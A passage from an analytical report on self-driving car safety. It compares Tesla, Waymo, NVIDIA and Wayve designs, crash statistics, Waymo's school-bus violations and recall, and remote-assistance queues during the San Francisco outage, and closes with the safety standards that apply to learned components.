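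So investigators can learn a good deal without an engineered interface between perception and planning. They can establish what the cameras recorded, when the car warned the driver and, at least in some cases, whether the system was tracking the vehicle ahead. Tesla also estimated the effect of a repair, telling NHTSA that an update to the visibility component might have affected three of the nine crashes. This estimate is vaguer than Uber's prediction of braking four seconds earlier, though both came from the companies involved.

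Logs can also show who was in control without investigators needing to know how the network works. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside. The driver had engaged FSD, but preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) show that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

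Secrecy and poor records also limit these investigations. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records raise questions about how much the public can learn from them.

The clearest difference from Tempe is in what investigators ask for. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for logs, annotated video and renderings of the car's planned path. It also asks how many training examples for the visibility component showed fog, glare or airborne dust, how often the component was wrong, and where Tesla set its threshold for a warning. If very few examples showed dust, that could plausibly explain a crash in a dust cloud. Tesla would have to retrain the component with more dust examples and test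 it again to find out whether it did.

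## Waymo, NVIDIA and Tesla: engineered checks and end-to-end driving on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's cars both now drive with large networks trained end-to-end. Waymo adds outputs that engineers can read and a separate check on every planned path. Its crash record is better than Tesla's and much better documented, but the two fleets differ in so many other ways that their crash rates can't show whether these engineered parts are the reason.

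### How Waymo's driving model works

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a foundation model (a large network that serves many purposes) with three main parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when another vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

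Much of what passes between these parts consists of embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from engineers. When the decoder makes a mistake in training, the correction also adjusts the two parts that feed it. A hand-written entry for a pedestrian might contain a position and a speed, whereas a learned one can also reflect how the person is holding their head, arms and legs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, thinks nobody could write down a list of variables sufficient for good driving.

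The model also outputs explicit representations of objects, their attributes and road elements such as lanes. Waymo uses these to check paths while driving, to run simulations and to grade the car's behaviour. So although Waymo trains the network end-to-end, the full system is a hybrid in which engineers defined some of the interfaces.

After a crash, investigators could look up whether the model had detected a pedestrian. If it had, they still wouldn't know how much the detection influenced the path, because the decoder also used the embeddings. The drone policy SkyDreamer has the same limitation. The car itself runs a smaller network trained to reproduce the large model's behaviour. Engineers have to test this smaller network separately, as with the ACAS Xu networks that imitate a table.

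### An "AI-based" check with hard limits

In the December post, Waymo says that a separate onboard validation layer verifies the paths its driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the layer as an independent, "AI-based" system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check every proposed path against traffic laws and hard physical constraints. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as "a hard backstop".

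The two accounts are compatible, but the second leaves open how much of the check engineers can verify. For a red light, one possible design uses a trained network to identify which light applies to the car's lane, and a written rule that rejects any path crossing the stop line while that light is red. Engineers can prove that the rule does what it should, and test how often the network misreads a light. In another design, a network estimates from the scene and the path together the probability that the path is illegal, and the layer rejects any path whose estimated probability is above a fixed threshold. That threshold is also a hard limit, but engineers can find out how often the estimate is wrong only by testing.

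Waymo doesn't explain in either post which of its limits are formulas and which rely on learned judgement. A limit on braking distance could easily be a formula, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but a legal duty to drive with reasonable care could not. If the layer relies on learned judgement for most of the dangers that matter, a safety case still has to show that this judgement is reliable.

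Where the check gets its information also matters. According to the December post, the world decoder produces signals for validating paths, and the explicit objects come from the driving model too. If the layer depends on these alone, it could miss a pedestrian who is missing from the model's output. The August post calls the layer independent but doesn't say whether it has its own perception.

### Waymo's objections to both extremes

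In the August post, Waymo rejects the older style of engineering as firmly as it rejects pure end-to-end driving. Its early cars used separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing green lights. The company now calls this "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, and prefers to let data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. This account, from engineers who built such a system, supports the complaint that hand-coded parts eventually become too numerous to manage.

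Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Thirumalai's reasons are that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car can't start over after a mistake. According to the August post, engineers also can't easily tell how a fully end-to-end system makes its decisions.

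Waymo has tried end-to-end driving, so its view deserves some weight. But neither the interview nor the post gives test results, such as how often an end-to-end version crashed in simulation. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells carmakers DRIVE AV, which it describes as two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. One is safety-certified and has its own perception and planning. The other is end-to-end and runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, to handle complicated and unusual situations. DRIVE AV debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a human driver still has to supervise.

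A second stack can do more than a check on the first one's output can. It does its own perception, so it may still detect a cyclist that Alpamayo misses. Its planner could also supply the safe alternative path that a car needs after rejecting the original one. This makes the design look much like the Simplex architecture, with the classical stack as the trusted fallback.

Simplex also needs a switching rule, and NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how the car chooses when the stacks disagree. If the classical stack detects an obstacle that isn't there, giving it priority would cause needless braking, but ignoring the classical stack would remove the safety check it provides. Both stacks could also fail at once if they share a camera and the sun blinds it.

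In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA says it built its wider safety system on development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. The certification is structural evidence of how carefully NVIDIA works, but a carmaker can't use it to estimate how often the combined system will fail in traffic.

### Why Tesla and Wayve chose end-to-end driving

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company used to favour an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla therefore replaced its old code with an end-to-end system. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes him in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

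Suppose a delivery van is blocking a car's lane on a two-way street. The car can wait or cross the centre line. A sensible driver considers how far ahead the road is clear, whether the van is likely to leave soon and how many people are stuck behind. An engineer writing a rule must put a number on each of these factors and on how they trade off. Recordings of good drivers contain thousands of such decisions, so a network can learn the trade-offs without anyone stating them.

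This is a good argument for using a learned policy for ordinary driving, but a much weaker one against a separate check, because a car's stopping distance doesn't depend on anyone's values. Elluswamy's remark also implies that Tesla gave up something useful, since code that is easier to debug is usually easier to audit.

The British company Wayve has opposed hand-engineered driving since it started in 2017. It trains one network for the entire driving task and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies expect the Bitter Lesson to apply to driving. The learned planners that overtook PDM-Closed in simulation give that expectation some support.

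### How different are the designs?

Lee argues that the differences are smaller than either side wants to admit. Waymo no longer relies on a clunky collection of hand-written rules, although many people, especially Tesla fans, believe it does. Lee thinks that if Waymo removed its sensor fusion encoder, the remaining network would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's. Wayve's system diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Lee reports no public details of how it works, but Wayve has written about an emergency reflex that could use additional kinds of sensors. Lee suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down such parts because investors like the idea of a radically new approach.

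Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, not its internal structure. A company can train several modules together and still test each one. For example, if engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the sensor fusion encoder found them all.

Lee's comparison is convincing for the networks that do the driving. For a safety case, the bigger difference may be the separate layer that can reject a path. Tesla and Wayve might have something comparable, but neither has described one in enough detail for outsiders to rely on it.

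### Waymo's crashes against a human benchmark

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study of its overall crash rates, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

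| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts the benchmark to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

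That last adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be 74% without it, instead of 82%, because the human injury rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56. The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer events, about three crashes compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

The benchmark represents how people drive, including drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo car is better than an attentive driver. Waymo also says these statistics aren't meant to establish that its cars are safe enough. It judges that before each release, using a safety case and other internal reviews.

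### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger collected crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases such as a parking gate touching a car, which left 736 incidents. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

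Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers only in Austin, where it had just two qualifying crashes.

Estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco differ widely, from 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's study to 1.27 in the IIHS study. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted human driving throughout the wider urban area, whereas Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its taxis use and corrected for unreported crashes. The studies also cover different years and count Waymo's own crashes differently. One found a 90% reduction relative to human drivers and the other 76%. There is little doubt that Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower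 than the human rate, but how much lower is uncertain.

Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. This benefits the people who would have been in the car, but it is unrelated to how well the software drives.

The study also offers some evidence on whether engineered checks make cars too timid. A car that often braked for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be zero, but there is no sign of an increase.

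### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars, and by mid-February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes (Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026)). EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and compared the result with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. On these numbers, Tesla's cars crash nearly nine times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) instead used Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

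The first comparison mixes incompatible figures because companies have to report many incidents that no human driver would take to the police. For example, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole, after which a passenger said they had sought medical care. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

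The human figure also seems to count crashes, while the Tesla figure counts crashed Teslas. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Based on the national totals that Waymo cites to explain this mistake, human drivers travel about 540,000 miles per crash but only about 300,000 per crashed vehicle. With the second figure, Tesla's crash rate is about five times the human rate instead of nine. But the safety monitors may have prevented some crashes, so the software alone could be worse than the reports suggest.

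Tesla's secrecy made its safety record harder to assess. Until May 2026, it was the only operator to redact every description of its crashes, according to Electrek. When it released descriptions of 17 crashes, most turned out not to be the system's fault, and EVwire calculated an average speed of 5.9 mph. Tesla also took five months to add minor injuries and a hospital visit to one crash report. In March, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) noted that without specific mileage from Tesla, nobody could tell whether the fleet was getting safer.

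In July 2026, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The second claim depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", because it had filed reports of several driverless crashes by then. Some were clearly not its fault, including the two reported from mid-June to mid-July, in which human drivers hit a stopped or parked Tesla (Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*).

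The fullest count, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, lists 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Of these, 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which the newsletter treats as a sign that safety got worse. But if both mileage figures are right, the cars drove about four times as far in August and September as in all the months before, and the crash rate would have fallen from roughly 24 per million miles to about 9.

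Over the whole period, Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, though allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reports in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, before any filtering for severity. The comparison is rough because the IIHS count excludes private property, which lowers Waymo's rate, but covers years when companies had to report almost any contact, which raises it. Tesla's cars probably crash more often than Waymo's, but these figures can't establish by how much.

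Tesla's new Cybercab, a taxi designed for driverless service, had eight reported crashes by mid-November, four of them without a human driver on board. One was a contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and another sent someone to hospital (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

### Why the records don't settle the argument about structure

Sensors are the most obvious alternative explanation for Waymo's better record. Its cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Waymo says its experiments showed far better visibility with all three. Lidar would probably help an end-to-end network too, for instance in glare, which is part of NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

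The cars also work in different conditions. Waymo gives its cars detailed maps, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts think Waymo's record shows less because its cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Waymo had also been testing for more than 15 years by the time Tesla's service was a year old.

Waymo's remote staff advise the car, while Tesla's can take over the driving. Motorhead found five reports of a Tesla crashing while a remote operator was driving it, and no crashes under remote driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. In four of the five, the Tesla had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself, so the software failed to finish the journey but a person caused the collision. A simple crash count doesn't distinguish these crashes from one in which a network drives into a pole.

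The Cruise crash shows that hand-written logic isn't enough to ensure safety, even with lidar and maps. In the IIHS data, 35% of Cruise's reported incidents were serious enough for a police report, about twice Waymo's share. Cruise's crash rate is unknown because Waymo is the only company that publishes the mileage needed to calculate one. Waymo's explicit outputs and validation layer didn't stop its cars from repeatedly passing stopped school buses.

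Waymo's history may be more informative than the comparison with Tesla. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and note that earlier studies put it 64% below in 2017 and 55% below in 2024. Over those years, Waymo replaced many specialised modules with a few large networks. The change doesn't seem to have made its cars less safe, although the studies used different methods and the early cars had human test drivers on board.

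### What would isolate the effect of structure

A fair test would keep the car, sensors, maps, streets and remote staff the same and change only one part of the software. Engineers could measure the value of explicit objects by training two networks on identical data, requiring only one to output an object list, and comparing them in closed-loop simulation and then on the road with safety drivers.

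To evaluate its validation layer, Waymo could start with the vetoes its cars have already recorded. Engineers would simulate each rejected path to estimate how many crashes the layer prevented and how often it rejected a path that was fine. As in the audits that Salako and Muhammad describe, these estimates would depend on the simulator.

Nobody should switch off a safety check in driverless cars to see how many more people get hurt. But a company could randomly assign its cars to two designs that had both passed its release tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

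7.84 (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

million miles, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crash rates per million miles. If one design had Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes and the other had twice that, each group would need 35 million miles. Waymo's fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so the trial would take about four months. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 530 million miles per group, or five years at the same pace. For serious injuries, even a doubling would take about two decades to detect, by which time the company would have replaced both designs many times.

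## Waymo at school buses and dark traffic lights: explicit decisions at fleet scale

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in late 2025 they drove past school buses that had stopped for children and blocked streets in San Francisco during a power outage. The rule for each situation can be stated in one sentence, and in both cases people could soon identify a decision that had gone wrong. It's less clear how much identifying it helped, because thousands of cars were running the same software.

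### From an Atlanta video to a recall

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened an evaluation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other incidents.

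The news from Atlanta led Austin's school district to review video from the cameras on its buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a student was still in the road.

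Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) identifies one cause, a software feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The feature caused no trouble at school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The change was part of a release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

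The fault therefore appeared in a feature that nobody had changed. In the home robots, separate modules let engineers replace one part without retraining the others. In Waymo's case, a change to one part gave another part new inputs, and two sensible goals, waiting for the bus and not obstructing it, conflicted. Testing each part separately could easily have missed this.

With Waymo's fix, its cars prioritize waiting for the school bus over clearing the road. Engineers found the fault in October, and on October 30 a company committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule. All the affected cars had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event, so the recall of 3,067 vehicles that Waymo filed on December 10 required no further installation.

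Waymo stresses that the fault caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a child can step out from behind a bus so suddenly that the car may not be able to stop in time. In January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit her, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

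### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the district on November 5 that it had updated its software, and the district counted five more violations by November 20. These violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because the latest was on November 14, when some cars may still have had the old software.

A violation on December 1 is harder to excuse because the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation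 on January 23 (Education Week, 2026).

### The question sent to Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of the January incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

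The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in an office in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

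Remote assistance is fully a decision point because the log records the question, the answer and the time. This let the NTSB publish, within two months, the decision that failed. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and the log entry alone doesn't explain why the agent answered wrongly or why the software needed assistance.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents answer the cars' requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that a car can reject an agent's answer. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned gave similar assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, concludes that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. The doubt seems justified, because a car sends such a question when its software can't answer it with confidence, and then it has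 little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

The senator's staff also ask whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main problem, because the agents without US licences work overseas and Waymo's connections typically lag by a fraction of a second. A simpler weakness is that one wrong answer from the agent was enough to move a car that had already stopped safely.

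Waymo could add requirements before a car leaves a safe position, such as a second agent's agreement. Cars would then wait longer and Waymo would need more staff, which would have worsened the disruption during the San Francisco outage.

### Are people any better?

Human drivers illegally pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district installed its cameras. Waymo's cars did it 24 times in half a school year, compared with roughly 3,500 times for human drivers over the same length of time. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if its cars made up about 0.7% of the traffic that meets a stopped bus, and would be higher if they made up less.

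In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses, which would imply a share of about 0.07%. Koopman also notes that Waymo believes its cars were better than people from the start. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, and those counts would largely settle the dispute.

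Koopman's other criticism applies to the safety case. He argues that either the cars had always passed school buses and Waymo should have known, or the behaviour was new and the miles driven with earlier software did not predict it. The recall report supports the second explanation for at least the 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the August release. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, before the next major change to their predictions caused them to break a basic traffic law.

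### A rule, and knowing that it applies

The rule "stay stopped while the bus's signals are active" is simple enough for engineers to write as a runtime check that rejects any path past a bus marked as having active signals, and they could prove that the check always does this. It would probably have prevented the violations that Waymo traced to the August release, because the software in those cars had already detected a reason to wait.

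The proof would not have helped on January 12, because the agent's answer meant that the signals were inactive and the rule no longer applied. In Atlanta, by Waymo's account, the signals were not visible to the car. In both cases, the car would still pass the bus even though the proof held.

Recognition is difficult here partly because the same object can mean different things. Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something very different from one on a post. He would expect a system trained end-to-end to struggle with uncommon situations that have their own rules, though he doesn't claim this caused the incidents. The one fault Waymo has publicly explained was a different kind of problem, in which the software prioritized two goals in the wrong order.

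Some rules avoid the recognition problem. The Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee compliance. A car needs only a clock to follow that rule, and anyone can check whether it did. But the rule would have taken Waymo's cars out of service for about eight hours each school day, including both rush hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses.

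Waymo's refusal is easier to defend if its cars were better than human drivers around buses, since people would otherwise have driven many of the same trips. Koopman's estimate, if right, weakens that defense. An outside regulator would need Waymo's own data on those encounters to judge the decision.

### The San Francisco outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the reply before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

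Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems in the first hours. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above the usual level, which slowed replies and left cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, about two per car.

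The evidence of harm doesn't depend on the larger figure. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. Crash rates don't include ambulance delays, so Waymo's benchmark against human drivers would miss this harm.

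### Why the queue grew

Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked during smaller outages. The same precaution can fail during a large outage, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can then handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, and the fleet makes about 13 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently of each other, more than 40 requests will arrive in about one minute out of a billion, so 20 agents seem like more than enough.

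Then the power fails. Each moving car reaches a dark light every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in eight of them, so it sends a request every 16 minutes. The fleet now produces 50 requests a minute, and a queue forms. A waiting car reaches no more lights, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send only 40 requests a minute. If *N* cars are stopped,

(800 − *N*) / 16 = 40,

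so *N* is 160. The agents clear 40 cars a minute, so each car stands still for about four minutes. The table adds two variations.

| Invented conditions | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped at any time | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 13 | 7 | 30 seconds |
| Outage | 50 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| Outage, with answers taking 45 seconds | 50 | 373 | 14 minutes |
| Outage, with cars asking half as often | 25 | 12 | 30 seconds |

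Small changes have large effects once demand is near the agents' capacity. If confusing streets add 15 seconds to each answer, the number of stopped cars more than doubles. If the cars send half as many requests, the queue almost disappears. The example leaves out the traffic the stopped cars hold up, including other Waymos.

One event can trigger requests for help from all the cars, just as fog can blind two sensing systems at once, so it is a mistake to treat the requests as independent. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. That ratio may be ample on a normal day, but an assessor can't infer from it what happens when hundreds of cars in one city need help within the same few minutes.

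In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the outage an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. But the software generated the requests and kept the cars waiting in the road until somebody replied. A safety case therefore has to cover the cars and the staff together. In a later post, *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) likewise argues that what matters is whether the combination of robotaxi and remote assistant is acceptably safe.

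In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether pausing in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. He also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered requests could have mattered. Answering the car at the front of a jam first might free several behind it, but only if the request system treats the fleet as a whole. Smith adds that if an outage had also cut off wireless communications, the cars could have received no help.

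### Did naming the decision speed up the repair?

For the dark signals, it probably did. Within three days, Waymo publicly blamed the backlog of confirmations. By January 30, it had set up an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. Engineers can test this change, shown in the last row of the example, by simulating a surge of requests, though only another large outage will test it fully.

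The repair covers only one reason many cars might stop at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos blocked San Francisco's traffic again on July 4, 2026, this time after running out of charge.

The record on school buses is worse. Within eight weeks, Waymo repaired the fault it had identified. Explicit priorities probably made that easier, because an engineer could see which goal had taken priority and reverse the order. But on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to investigate whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete.

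The total number of incidents is hidden, as the blog Bot Mutiny (2026) points out, but Austin's count gives a minimum. The district had recorded 19 violations by November 14, before the update was complete. If NHTSA included them all, it must know of at least 20 later ones, many more than the handful Austin had reported by mid-January.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between then and the opening of the query. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about 30 in that time, so something has almost certainly improved there, provided that the cameras still catch every violation and Waymo's cars still meet as many buses. By the rule of three, the rate is now below about 0.15 a week with 95% confidence. The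 evidence is weaker elsewhere. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a car break the law.

Making a decision explicit helped Waymo fix that decision. But its cars passed stopped school buses for several reasons, including a wrong priority and a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan, so fixing one decision left other causes in place. A year after the first fix, NHTSA is still trying to establish what caused the incidents that followed it.

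## What safety standards ask of engineered and learned components

Assessors use published standards and, increasingly, law to decide whether a driverless car is safe enough. The oldest of the main standards assumes that engineers wrote down what every part of the car must do. Later ones allow learned parts, and none prohibits end-to-end driving. But a company's choice of architecture determines which claims it can prove and which it has to support with tests.

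### From traced requirements to training data

Carmakers have used ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, since 2011. It covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often a car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could regain control. Together, the ratings set a level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Engineers then break the goal of avoiding the hazard into requirements for each system, circuit and program. They keep records that link every requirement to the part that meets it and the test that checks it.

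This works well for a braking rule, which becomes a few lines of code and a set of tests. But a requirement to detect stopped vehicles leads to a network with millions of parameters, and no engineer can point to the ones that satisfy it. The usual measure of thorough testing is also not useful for a network. At level D, the standard strongly recommends tests that exercise every condition behind every branch in the code. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, with few branches, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

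ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. The Uber crash in Tempe is an example, because the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions as designed. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the car to address known hazards and test for unknown ones. The standard applies to hand-written rules as much as to neural networks.

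ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard from December 2024, extends both of these to AI components. It requires engineers to specify, check and maintain the training data, and to argue that the component is safe enough for its role. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out how to build such an argument in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, for instance, engineers might have to show that the training images include enough stopped lorries at night and in rain.

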